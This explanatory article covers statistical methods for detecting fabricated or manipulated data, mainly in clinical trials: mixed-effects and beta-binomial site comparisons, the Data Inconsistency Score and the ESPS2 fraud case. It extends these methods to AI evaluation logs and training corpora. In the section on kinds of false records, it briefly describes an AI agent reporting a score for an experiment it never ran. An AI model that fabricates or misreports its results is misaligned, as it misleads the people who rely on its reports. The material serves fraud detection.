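# Statistical detection of fabricated or manipulated evaluation records and training data

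## What the checks look for, and in what kinds of data

Statistical detection of fabricated data means searching a dataset for patterns that honest measurement would rarely produce. An analyst compares one hospital's blood pressure readings with those of other hospitals, or looks for repeated rows in a spreadsheet, and flags whatever does not fit for a closer look. Biostatisticians developed many of the methods for clinical trials, in which dozens of hospitals collect the same measurements under one protocol and a sponsor (usually a drug company or a university) pools them. The methods may also apply to newer kinds of data, such as the logs of tests run on AI models and the text used to train them.

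### Origins in clinical trials

The clinical work grew out of scandals. *Research misconduct and data fraud in clinical trials* (George, 2015) recounts how Roger Poisson, an investigator in a group of American breast cancer trials, falsified data to enroll ineligible patients and lost access to research funding for eight years. Buyse, George and colleagues (1999) noted that such cases drew heavy press coverage but little reaction from statisticians, and argued that statisticians should help to prevent fraud, detect it and determine how much it had changed a trial's result.

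Sponsors mostly relied on site visits. A monitor travels to each hospital and compares the case report form, the trial's standard data sheet, with the hospital's own notes. Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012), in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*, put the cost of on-site monitoring at up to 30% of the budget of a large global trial. The comparison catches copying errors, but it can miss anything that was already false in the notes. Venet and colleagues also cite a review of 268 problems that monitors had found on visits during an HIV trial in Africa. The central database already showed 76 of them, central checks could have found another 179, and only 13 needed a visit. Those figures cover only what the visitors noticed, and "could have found" is a judgement after the fact, but they make routine visits to every hospital hard to justify on grounds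 of data quality alone. (Visits have other uses, such as checking that patients gave consent.)

Regulators came to a similar view. The FDA (2013), the US drug regulator, announced guidance on concentrating oversight where the risks lie, which Gaffney (2013), in *New FDA Guidance Calls for Increased Emphasis on Centralized Trial Monitoring*, reported as a push towards central review of the data. The ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, now allows central monitoring to supplement site visits or be used alone. In its good-practice guideline, E6(R3), it asks monitors to look for an unexpected lack of variability and for potential data manipulation. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well sponsors do this because, as Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025) note in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, sponsors do not routinely report what their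 checks find.

### Five ways a record can be false

A record is one stored observation, such as a patient visit, a model's scored answer to one test item, a vote or a training document. A source is whoever or whatever produced a group of records, such as a hospital, an evaluator, an annotator, a model or a website. Fabrication means recording data that nobody measured or that the stated process never generated. Manipulation means altering, copying, selecting or relabelling real data so that they misrepresent what happened. In the US definitions that George quotes, "falsification" means changing or omitting data, so it largely overlaps with manipulation. This section separates five forms of fabrication and manipulation because they leave different traces.

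- Invented records describe observations that never took place. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, describes a spreadsheet with repeated runs of numbers in one treatment group. The trial's authors explained that a medical student had made the data up. An AI agent that reports a score for an experiment it never ran has done the same thing.
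- Altered records start as real measurements, and someone then changes a value. One psychiatric trial admitted only patients who scored below 20 on a symptom scale. Venet and colleagues found that investigators tended to report lower scores just before randomisation, so that two-thirds of patients qualified where the designers had expected half.
- Copied records repeat an earlier observation in place of a new one. In an eye-disease trial, one centre entered a patient's blood pressure as 130/80 and breathing rate as 16 on six occasions running, then as 120/80 and 16 on the next three.
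- Selectively kept records are all real, and the missing ones would change the picture. A project named COMPare checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found trials that left out outcomes they had promised to report and added an average of 5.4 new ones, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. An evaluator who runs a model five times and stores only the best run would be doing something similar.
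- Mislabelled records carry a false statement of where they came from. Auditors at one trial centre discovered that the staff had filled in questionnaires meant for the patients.

The forms overlap. The questionnaires were also invented, in that they did not reflect the patients' own experience, and a copied blood pressure replaces a measurement that was probably never taken. But the distinction helps in choosing a check. Venet and colleagues expect invented values to vary too little, or to resemble each other too closely across repeated measurements, and values altered for a purpose to have a distorted distribution, like the psychiatric scores.

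### The common structure of the data

Venet and colleagues describe trial data as nested, with measurements within visits, visits within patients, patients within investigators, investigators within centres, and centres within countries. An analyst can make comparisons at each level. Randomisation also allows comparisons between treatment groups, which should differ only by chance before treatment begins. A real treatment effect should be roughly the same size in every centre.

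AI evaluations and training corpora can be laid out in the same way.

| | Clinical trial | AI evaluation | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Trial site | Evaluator or model | Contributor, such as a website or an annotator |
| Unit | Patient | Test item | Document |
| Variables | Blood pressure, age, questionnaire score | Correctness, answer length, time taken | Length, vocabulary, date, label |
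| Repeated occasion | Visit | Repeated run | Version |

AI evaluations don't correspond exactly to trials. An analyst can see which test items other models often got wrong, because different models can answer the same items, whereas different hospitals treat different patients. Repeated results are less informative than in trials, however. A patient's blood pressure varies from visit to visit, but a model run without sampling randomness may return the same answer every time, so identical runs are not suspicious in that case.

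These checks are harder to apply to corpora than to trial data. The trial methods depend on every centre following the same protocol and filling in the same form. Websites follow no common protocol, they differ enormously for innocent reasons, and many documents exist in a single version. A source has to be very odd to stand out amid that much variation.

### Why invented data tend to stand out, and when they do not

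The methods assume that a whole table of plausible values is harder to invent than a single value. A convincing set of patient records must have the right spread within each patient and between patients, the right relations between variables, natural-looking final digits and a realistic scatter of missing values. With just 20 variables, there are 190 pairs whose correlations could expose the forgery. Venet and colleagues add that people are bad at generating random numbers and forget natural constraints, such as the rarity of clinic visits on Sundays. Unusually tidy data can also be a clue. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study of an antibiotic, treated unusually few missing values and unusually few data queries as signs of possible fraud.

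Carlisle's audit is some evidence for the premise. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He identified false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had the spreadsheet of individual patients, and in 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only the summary figures in the manuscript. The gap overstates the value of spreadsheets, because he at first requested them for trials that had already aroused suspicion and later for trials from seven countries. It remained very large when he adjusted for submission date and for how odd the summary figures looked, though he did not adjust for country. Stronger evidence is that 61 of the 73 trials with false data had baseline averages that passed his test at the 0.01 level, even though their individual rows looked wrong.

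Fabrication is harder to detect when the forger has real data to copy. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes three ways to fake a sample in large tables of measurements on genes and other molecules. The crudest method draws a random number from each variable's observed range, and reproduces little besides that range. The second picks values that occur in the real data for each variable, so each column looks authentic, but drawing them independently destroys the relations between columns. The third starts with a real sample and repeatedly blanks out values and re-estimates them from the rest, which should preserve many of those relations.

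An even simpler method is to steal whole records. Venet and colleagues mention documented cases in which the "patients" came from a database of real people who had never entered the trial. The correlations and missing values in such records are all genuine, so an analyst without the original database may find nothing wrong. Submitting one model's log under another model's name would be similarly hard to detect. Small alterations are also hard to catch. Changing a single score from 21 to 19 can let an ineligible patient into a trial while leaving the rest of the record intact, so such changes are detectable only when someone makes them often enough to distort the distribution of scores.

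### p-values, sensitivity and the affected share

Suppose 2% of visits in a trial fall on a weekend, but one site has recorded 5 of its 50 visits on weekends. If the site works like the others and its visits are independent, the number of weekend visits follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a probability of 0.02. This is the null distribution, which describes the results to expect when nothing unusual is going on. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here, that means five or more weekend visits, and the p-value is about 0.003.

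A small p-value therefore means that the data fit the null distribution badly, possibly because the distribution itself is wrong. Carlisle combined the p-values of each trial's baseline variables into one and found 25 trials below 0.01, where he expected about 5. He assumed that the variables were independent, but some, such as height and weight, are correlated. Proschan and Shaw (2020) worked through the theory in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* and concluded that inconsistency with chance is extremely difficult to prove without information about those correlations.

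Anyone who uses such a test must choose a threshold for flagging a source. Sensitivity is the probability that the test flags an affected source, meaning one that is fabricated or manipulated. Specificity is the probability that it leaves a genuine source unflagged, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The affected share, which statisticians usually call the contamination rate, is the fraction of sources (or records) that are affected. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 sources, an affected share of 2%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

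| | Affected | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Although the check performs respectably by both measures, only 16 of the 65 sources it flags, or about one in four, are affected. If the affected share were 10%, the same check would flag 80 affected and 45 genuine sources, and nearly two in three flags would be correct. The probability that a flag is correct thus depends on the affected share, which the analyst seldom knows.

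Published error rates also need careful interpretation. A review of site-monitoring methods, *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, lists a test on real trial data in which some settings flagged the fraudulent centre every time, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. However, the trial had only one known fraudulent centre, which is little evidence for estimating sensitivity. A source that raises no flag may also still contain fabricated data. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal published it, before he sorted its spreadsheet by age, height and weight and saw the copied blocks.

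### How common trial fraud is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of trials with false data. George cites a meta-analysis of 21 surveys of researchers in which 2.0% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.5%) and 14.1% reported such conduct by colleagues (9.9 to 19.7%). The first figure is probably too low, since people do not readily confess. For the second, several respondents may have reported the same notorious colleague. Both figures are percentages of researchers, not of trials.

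Counts of suspect trials vary even more. Carlisle's 44% comes from a sample chosen partly by suspicion and partly by country, so it cannot be used as a general rate. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that a strict threshold, applied to the baseline summaries of 5,087 trials, flagged about 1.6% of those not retracted. Such screening probably misses a good deal, because many of the false datasets Carlisle found had unremarkable averages. At the high end, *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* repeats an estimate that 25% of published trials "may be flawed or fraudulent", which does not separate flawed trials from fraudulent ones.

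George, Buyse and Piantadosi (2022) observe in *Fraud in Clinical Trials* that few cases have come to light compared with the number of trials worldwide. This count is a minimum, since it excludes undetected fraud. Even a sound estimate across trials would not show the share affected within any one trial, because most trials might contain no fraudulent sites and a few might contain several.

### Inconsistency and intent

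George places data errors on a spectrum from honest mistakes through misunderstanding and sloppiness to fraud, with intent separating fraud from the rest. The US federal rule on research misconduct, in the text provided by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), similarly excludes honest error and defines what it means to act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. These distinctions depend on a person's state of mind, which a p-value does not measure.

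Venet and colleagues describe a flag that had an innocent cause. In one trial, several centres in a single country reported averages for one variable that differed from those everywhere else. Inspectors visited and found that all of these centres used equipment from the same miscalibrated lot. The statistical check was right that the data were wrong, but nobody had fabricated them. The weekend visits in the earlier example might likewise come from a clinic that opens on Saturdays.

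Carlisle calls a trial a "zombie" if its false data are bad enough to destroy its value, whether the authors were lying or incompetent, and he acknowledges that the label reflects his own judgement. That may be enough for an editor deciding what to publish, but it is not enough for an accusation. His journal published two trials whose original submissions contained false data, after working with the authors to correct errors that the editors considered unintentional and fairly minor.

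Proschan and Shaw offer their diagnostic as a trigger for further investigation. The evidence that settles whether fraud occurred usually comes from outside the dataset, from calibration records, interviews or physical samples. In ESPS2, a stroke-prevention trial, measurements of the trial drugs in patients' blood proved fraud at one centre. For an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent would be the server's record of which requests the evaluator sent, when, and to which model.

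## Comparing one source with all the others

Central statistical monitoring compares data from all sites in a clinical trial centrally to find sites that differ from the others. In its most thorough form, software runs hundreds of tests on each site and combines the p-values into one score. The individual tests are fairly simple. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how large a difference must be to deserve attention, since honest sites also differ.

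### One measurement, many sources

For a continuous variable such as height, Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, write each value as a sum of three parts:

y = μ + source effect + residual

Here μ is the overall mean, the source effect is the difference between one site's typical value and μ, and the residual is the difference between one patient's value and that site's typical value. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it mixes a fixed quantity (μ) with random ones. The source effects come from a normal distribution, so honest sites may differ, but rarely by much. The residuals come from a second normal distribution with the same spread at every site.

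Averaging n records divides the residual variance by n. It does nothing to the source effect, which all records from that site share. The average of a genuine site therefore follows a normal distribution around μ, with

variance = between-source variance + within-source variance / n

The software estimates μ and both variances from all the data, computes a two-sided p-value for each site's average, and flags the site if the p-value falls below a threshold, here 0.05. Fabricated sites also contribute to these estimates, but this does little harm if such sites are rare.

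Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between sources and 1 within them, and every source has 100 records. The average of a genuine source then has a variance of 0.3² + 1²/100 = 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Suppose also that a fabricated source averages 1 unit above the mean, and a genuine source averages 0.5 units above it because its patients are sicker. The table shows how many standard deviations each lies from the mean (its z-score) under this test and under one that ignores natural differences between sources and uses only the second term of the variance.

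| | Mixed-effects test | Test that ignores natural differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source, shifted by 1 | z = 3.2 (p = 0.002) | z = 10 (p < 0.000001) |
| Genuine source, differs by 0.5 | z = 1.6 (p = 0.11) | z = 5 (p < 0.000001) |

The mixed-effects test flags only the fabricated source, while the other test flags both. More data makes the other test worse. With 10,000 records per source, it would give the genuine source a z-score of 50, because that source differs from the average, though for an innocent reason. Under the mixed-effects test, the same source could never score above 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7.

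This tolerance can let fabricated data pass. In one real trial, patients were 171.35 cm tall on average, with a standard deviation of 3.55 cm between sites and 9.48 cm within them. By the formula above, a site with 100 patients would fall below the 0.05 threshold only if its average were more than 7.2 cm from the overall mean. Someone who invented 100 patients and made them 5 cm too short on average would pass. The test that ignores natural differences between sites would detect this fabrication, since it flags any difference above 1.9 cm, but it would also flag many honest sites.

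Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, leave out the random source effect. They compare each site with the grand mean, the average over all sites weighted by their size, and correct for the number of comparisons. Given enough records, almost any site will differ significantly in their test, so they advise against relying on p-values alone and recommend a confidence interval for each site's deviation. The analyst sets the tolerance by deciding beforehand how large a deviation would matter, then checks whether the whole interval stays within that limit. Choosing the limit requires knowledge of the subject, whereas the mixed-effects model estimates its tolerance from the data. With only a handful of sites, the analyst's limit may be the better choice, because a few sites give a very rough estimate of how much sites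 normally vary.

Desmet and colleagues applied their test to body temperatures in an ongoing trial with 218 centres. Twelve centres in one country had miscalibrated thermometers, probably the same faulty equipment that Venet and colleagues describe. The readings were slightly too low but still passed the database's routine range checks. The test flagged 10 of the 12 centres and 2 of the other 206, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99%. This case was favourable to the test because the error shifted every temperature at a centre in the same direction.

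In the second example, a heart trial with 235 centres, the test flagged two centres for their patients' QT intervals, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, with p-values of about one in a million. The explanation turned out to be a difference in patient populations. The model treats differences between sites as normally distributed, so a clinic with unusual patients can get a very small p-value without any error in its data.

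### Events, missing values and dates

Many useful variables have only two values, such as whether a patient had a side effect, whether a laboratory result is missing or whether a visit fell on a Sunday. The binomial distribution is the obvious model for them, but it assumes that the event is equally probable at every site. Niangoran (2024) points out that it cannot adequately describe the extra variation that arises when the probability differs between sites.

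Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the beta-binomial model for central statistical monitoring*, deal with this in two steps. Each site first receives its own event probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. The number of events at the site then follows a binomial distribution with that probability. The combined distribution, the beta-binomial, has a mean proportion μ and an overdispersion ρ. The overdispersion is 0 when all sites share one probability and increases as they diverge. For n records, the variance of the event count is

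nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square bracket is the binomial variance, and the bracket accounts for natural differences between sites. In the experience of Desmet and colleagues, ρ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.05.

That is enough to change whether a site is flagged. The site in the earlier example, with 5 weekend visits out of 50 where 2% was normal, had a binomial p-value of about 0.003. With an overdispersion of 0.02, the probability of at least 5 weekend visits rises to about 0.03. Desmet and colleagues double this probability because a site might also have had too few events, which gives a p-value of 0.06, too high to flag the site.

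The correction grows with the number of records. In a trial with 37 centres, one centre was missing 165 of its 866 laboratory values (19%), compared with about 11% overall. The overdispersion was only 0.0038, but with 866 records it multiplies the variance by more than four. The p-value was 0.000000000015 under the binomial model and 0.002 under the beta-binomial model. The centre still stood out, but slow paperwork could plausibly explain the difference, since all the centres in this trial had been late in entering their laboratory results.

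The method can fail when an event almost never happens at most sites and almost always happens at a few. Desmet and colleagues constructed an example in which 96% of sites have an event rate of 0.1% and the other 4% have a rate of 99.9%. The test detected none of the high-rate sites, because the fitted beta distribution had become U-shaped, with high probability at both ends, so a rate near 100% did not look unusual. The remedy is to reshape the fitted distribution whenever the overall proportion is close to 0 or 1, so that rates at the opposite extreme become improbable again. In a trial with 122 centres, this lowered the p-value from 0.015 to 0.003 for a centre whose only two patients both lacked a health score. The adjustment restores detection without adding many false alarms, though the adjusted distribution is not meant to describe honest sites accurately.

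Tests can compare more than means and proportions. *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, by Wang, Schuette and Kam, lists 16 kinds of test in one software package. The tests fall roughly into the following groups.

| What the test compares | Example of a result that would stand out |
|---|---|
| Number of records and missing values | A site that never misses a measurement |
| Mean or proportion | Temperatures that are all slightly too low |
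| Spread between patients | Patients who resemble each other too closely |
| Spread within a patient over time | Blood pressure that hardly moves between visits |
| Outliers, identical values and values carried forward | The same reading at six visits running |
| Changes between categories | Patients who never move from "mild" to "moderate" |
| Dates | Visits on Saturdays and Sundays |
| Correlations between variables | Height and weight that are unrelated |

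The tests of spread are particularly relevant to fabrication because invented values tend to vary too little, even when their average is right. An imprecise instrument makes values vary too much. Many missing values suggest carelessness, but none at all may mean that someone filled the gaps with guesses.

Venet and colleagues recommend applying every suitable test to every variable in the database, including those nobody considers important. Many sponsors instead track a short list of "key risk indicators", such as the percentage of dropouts or overdue forms. A short list is easier to interpret, but it would probably have missed the copied blood pressures in the eye-disease trial, where blood pressure seemed unimportant. Testing everything also saves the sponsor from writing a new program for each trial. Venet and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this approach is less specific.

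### The Data Inconsistency Score

A trial with 60 sites and 838 tests per site produces 50,280 p-values. If all the data were genuine and every test well calibrated, about 2,500 of them would still fall below 0.05, so an analyst cannot follow up every small p-value. The Data Inconsistency Score reduces each site's 838 p-values to one number.

The software first arranges the p-values in a matrix with a row for each site and a column for each test. The patent on the procedure, *Methods for central monitoring of research trials*, includes a step that identifies faulty tests and removes their columns. The software then takes a weighted geometric mean of each row. A geometric mean is an average on the logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as the step from 0.1 to 0.01. An ordinary average would barely change if a p-value fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, although the smaller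 value is far stronger evidence.

The weights are needed because many tests overlap. Without them, a site could look very bad merely because the trial recorded one problem in ten different ways. Suppose a site has p-values of 0.001 for systolic blood pressure, 0.001 for diastolic blood pressure, and 0.5 for each of two unrelated variables. The unweighted geometric mean is 0.022. The two blood pressures come from the same reading, so one faulty cuff would affect both. If each gets half the normal weight, the mean rises to 0.063.

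A geometric mean of p-values is not a p-value. At a genuine site, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean of many of them should be near 0.37. With 838 independent tests, it would nearly always lie between 0.34 and 0.40, so a mean of 0.30 would be extremely unusual, although a single p-value of 0.30 would not be. Real tests are not independent, which widens the range by an amount that no simple formula gives. The software therefore uses resampling, which redraws the data many times and recomputes the geometric mean each time, to find out how often chance alone would give such a low value. That frequency is the site's overall p-value.

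The score is minus the base-10 logarithm of this p-value. A score of 1.3 corresponds to p = 0.05, a score of 2 to p = 0.01, and a score of 5 to p = 0.00001. Sites above 1.3 get a flag.

Averaging is better at detecting problems that affect many variables slightly than those that affect one variable severely. With 838 independent tests of equal weight, a single p-value of one in a million would shift the average by less than half of its ordinary chance variation. A centre that falsified only the eligibility score could therefore keep an unremarkable overall score. Analysts can guard against this by also checking the individual p-values, corrected for the number of tests. Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019) compared the options on data from a large Japanese trial in gastric cancer. They altered the data of some centres by computer, then had the software run by a team that did not know which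 centres had been altered. Using the score and the corrected p-values together generally caught slightly more of the altered centres and raised slightly more false alarms. Specificity was above 93% in every scenario, but even 93% would mean about four false alarms in a trial with 60 genuine sites.

A single score also doesn't show why a source was flagged, so an analyst has to go back to the individual tests. Venet and colleagues summarised the matrix differently for the trial in which staff had filled in the patients' questionnaires. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many columns into a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible, and plotted each centre as a point. Most centres clustered around the origin. The fraudulent one lay furthest away, and its small p-values came from the questionnaire data, in which both the averages and the spread were unusual.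 Two other centres were almost as far out, but nobody had established whether anything was wrong with them.

In routine use, people decide how to respond when a site is flagged. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, an analysis of 1,111 sites in 159 trials, describes a system that repeats the tests at regular intervals, such as monthly. When a site crosses a threshold on a test, the system generates a "risk signal" for the study team. The team closes the signal at once if it sees no real problem, or keeps it open for investigation and correction.

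### The fraudulent centre in ESPS2

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried the Data Inconsistency Score on a real fraud. ESPS2 was a trial of aspirin and dipyridamole, another drug against blood clots, in people who had recently had a stroke or a transient attack with similar symptoms. Between 1989 and 1995 it randomised 7,040 patients at 60 centres in 13 countries. One centre, number 2013, contributed 438 of them. Most were real patients with the right kind of disease, but they never received the trial drugs.

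The organisers had suspected this centre from early on. According to the trial's report, which Venet and colleagues quote, neither intensive monitoring nor an external audit could establish its guilt or innocence. This made the trial a good test case, because the centre's paperwork was evidently good enough to pass inspection.

The analysts received the database in August 2020. They did not know which centre had committed the fraud, what it had done or how much of the data was false. The case had been public for more than twenty years, so the blinding partly depended on their not having read about it. The software ran 838 tests on each centre: 337 on missing data and reporting rates, 319 on categorical variables, 167 on continuous variables and 15 on counts, dates and correlations. Five centres scored above 1.3.

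| Centre | Patients | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more disease, more severe bleeding and more abnormal results |
| B (number 2013, fraudulent) | 438 | 4.14 | Only serious side effects reported, too little variation, many missing values |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Unusual vital signs and laboratory results, high rate of fatal stroke (2 patients) |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | High initial disability scores, low rate of correct drug use |
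| E | 143 | 1.46 | More associated conditions, and 72 patients dropped out |

The fraudulent centre ranked second. Its overall p-value was 0.00007, which would still be convincing after multiplying by 60 to allow for the number of centres. The top-ranked centre had enrolled an unusual group of patients, which de Viron and colleagues found could explain all of its discrepancies. The other three flagged centres had p-values of about 0.03. With 60 centres and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three flags, so these three may be due to chance, although de Viron and colleagues think they would deserve closer scrutiny in an ongoing trial.

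A sponsor working down this list would have investigated an honest centre first. That is tolerable, because two centres scored far above the rest and 58 others needed no urgent attention. But the sponsor could not have told from the scores alone that the centre with 4.14 was fraudulent and the one with 5.0 was not. The two centres had different kinds of anomaly. Centre A's patients were consistently sicker, in their medical histories, examinations and blood tests. At centre 2013, pulse and systolic blood pressure hardly varied between patients or from visit to visit. No patient had a minor side effect or a bleeding event, and the patients appeared to take their drugs with remarkable discipline.

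Most of these findings matched what the trial's organisers had noticed in the 1990s, including the very low rate of side effects, the steady blood pressures and a suspiciously constant number of returned capsules. The reanalysis also found that many laboratory measurements varied too little. The concentrations of the trial drugs in the blood samples were incompatible with the prescribed doses, and a later analysis of blood proteins indicated that all samples from the centre were mixtures of blood from a few individuals. If so, the laboratory had measured the samples correctly, and the results were similar because the blood came from the same people.

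These samples also provided conclusive evidence. The organisers excluded the centre, and a court convicted the investigator after a long legal process. Leaving out the centre's data did not materially change the trial's results. De Viron and colleagues note that fraud that affects all treatment groups equally tends to dilute the difference between them, so it should not make a useless drug look effective.

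De Viron and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the database to find out when the software could first have detected a problem. They chose each cut-off date by the share of centre 2013's follow-up visits that had taken place by then.

| Share of the centre's visits | Cut-off date | Patients at the centre | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
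| 25% | May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 30% | September 1991 | 241 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 50% | February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
| 75% | December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |
| 100% | June 1995 | 438 | 4.14 | 2 |

The centre first crossed the threshold in May 1991, when about 25% of its data was available. The organisers' suspicions led to a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992, an audit in January 1993, and confirmation of the fraud in June 1993. In theory, the software would have flagged the centre a year before the first assessment and two years before its exclusion.

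In practice, the gain would probably have been smaller. In May 1991 the centre ranked fourth, with a p-value of 0.018, which is not unusual among 60 centres. The sponsor would have had to look into three centres with higher scores and still take the fourth seriously. By February 1992, still four months before the organisers' assessment, the score had reached 2.88 and the signal was much harder to dismiss. De Viron and colleagues also point out that they worked with the final database, from which trial staff had already removed ordinary errors. In an ongoing trial, typing mistakes and wrong units add noise to every site's data.

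### A simpler procedure and a trained one

A separate team detected the same centre with a far simpler method. In *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure*, van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017) used only baseline data, which the centres collect before treatment starts. They ran seven analyses, each aimed at a feature they expected in fabricated data. Each analysis flags about 10% of the centres as the most suspicious. A centre with three or more flags counts as potentially fraudulent and requires further investigation.

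Requiring at least three flags reduces false alarms. If the seven analyses were independent, an honest centre would have about a 2.6% chance of getting three or more flags, so one or two of 60 honest centres would be flagged on average. The analyses probably overlap to some extent, which would raise that chance.

van den Bor and colleagues repeated the procedure as the trial data accumulated and found the fraudulent centre in most of these repetitions, with a proportion of false alarms that they considered low enough. Baseline data have the advantage of arriving early, since each patient supplies them at enrolment, whereas side effects and repeated measurements take months or years. They also miss a good deal. The absence of minor side effects and the excessive steadiness of blood pressure over time were among the strangest things about centre 2013, and neither shows up at baseline. Another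 weakness is that each analysis flags about a tenth of the centres even if all of them are honest, so the number of flags says nothing about whether a trial contains fraud at all. The team developed its procedure from expected features of fraud and illustrated it on a single trial, and it calls for an assessment on independent trials with known fabrication.

Both methods work without examples of fraud. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, instead trained their method on a trial in which 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. They started with 52 possible predictors of fraud from earlier publications, used factor analysis (which groups variables that move together) to reduce these to 18 independent ones, and built five risk scores from them. They recommend treating a centre that scores seven or more as high-risk.

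All five scores separated fraudulent centres from honest ones well, with areas under the curve from 0.90 to 0.95. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent centre scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

Nine fraudulent centres are very few for choosing among 18 predictors. Some predictors will fit by luck, and the scores will look better on the trial that produced them than on a new one. Pogue and colleagues applied the scores to a second trial, which contained no fabricated data, and found that high scores were about as rare among its honest centres as in the first. This supports the scores' specificity but doesn't measure their sensitivity. They say the scores still need testing on another trial with fraudulent centres and on trials outside heart disease.

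Learning from examples also has a more basic limit, because the nine centres all took part in the same trial. A score trained on them will detect fabrication that resembles theirs, but it may miss fabrication elsewhere that leaves different traces. The Data Inconsistency Score doesn't depend on examples because it flags any kind of difference, which is also why it ranked a centre with elderly, very sick patients first in ESPS2.

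### Who wrote the evidence

Much of the evidence for the Data Inconsistency Score comes from people with a commercial interest in it. CluePoints sells the software under the name SMART and has announced the allowance of a US patent on the method. Its employees co-wrote the ESPS2 reanalysis and the study by Trotta and colleagues, and one of its employees co-wrote the beta-binomial paper. The company also helped to fund and carry out the Trotta study.

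The results may still be right. Blinding prevented the analysts in both studies from adjusting their methods until they found the right centre, and anyone can check the formulas for the individual tests. Selective publication is harder to rule out. A company has little reason to publish a reanalysis in which its software missed the fraud, and sponsors seldom publish confirmed cases that outsiders could use to construct their own tests. The success of van den Bor and colleagues is more reassuring about centre 2013 than about the methods in general, because it concerns the same centre.

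The FDA offers a partial outside check, since it does not sell the software but examined it under a research agreement with CluePoints. *FDA experiences with a centralized statistical monitoring tool* (Wang, Schuette and Kam, 2024) describes how the agency used the tests and the overall score to rank sites from the data that companies submit. The FDA wants to choose which sites to inspect when it reviews a trial, whereas a sponsor hopes to correct problems while the trial is still running.

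The agency uses the ranking cautiously. Wang and colleagues explain in their presentation of the tool that they recommend a site for inspection only if it ranks near the top and is relatively large. They rerun the analysis without laboratory data and without questionnaires to see how much the ranking depends on them. Preparing the data can take a long time, particularly when a company has not followed the standard format, and the medical significance of an anomaly may not be obvious. The software works best with at least ten sites. If all the data in a trial are false, it finds nothing, because no site differs from the others.

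They conclude that the approach can be effective and efficient in selecting sites with data anomalies, which is a narrower claim than detecting fraud. They present results from one anonymised trial but do not report how often inspectors found wrongdoing at the flagged sites. Even that figure would leave the tool's sensitivity unknown, since false data at a low-ranked site would remain hidden unless the agency also inspected some unflagged sites.

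## How sensitivity depends on the number and size of the affected sources

Fabricated sources affect the mean and spread with which the mixed-effects test compares every source. If there are many of them, they can distort the mean and spread so much that none of them stands out. Desmet and colleagues calculated the error rates for the simplest case, in which every source has the same number of records and fabrication shifts the average of each affected source by the same amount.

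### Formulas for missed detections and false alarms

The error rates depend on the affected share, w, and the signal-to-noise ratio, s. This ratio is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of genuine sources' averages. In the earlier example with 100 records per source, that standard deviation was 0.32, so the source that was off by 1 unit had a ratio of about 3.2.

For simplicity, measure everything in units of that standard deviation and set the genuine mean to 0. The affected averages then scatter around s. When the software fits one normal distribution to the mixture, it gets a mean of ws and a standard deviation of

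R = √(1 + s²w(1 − w))

The affected sources thus pull the mean towards themselves and widen the apparent spread. The test flags any source whose average is more than zR away from ws, where z is 1.96 at the 5% level. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the two error rates are

missed detections = Φ(zR − s(1 − w)) − Φ(−zR − s(1 − w))

false alarms = Φ(sw − zR) + 1 − Φ(sw + zR)

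When the ratio is 4 and 2% of sources are affected, the cut-off lies 2.25 above the estimated mean, and an affected source lies on average 3.92 above that mean. The test misses such a source only if random variation lowers its average by more than 1.67, which happens about 5% of the time, so sensitivity is about 95%. If 30% of sources are affected at the same ratio, the cut-off rises to 4.09 but an affected source lies on average only 2.8 above the mean, so sensitivity drops to about 10%.

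| Affected share | Sensitivity, ratio 2 | Sensitivity, ratio 4 | Sensitivity, ratio 10 | False alarms, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47% | 95% | over 99% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | 1.1% |
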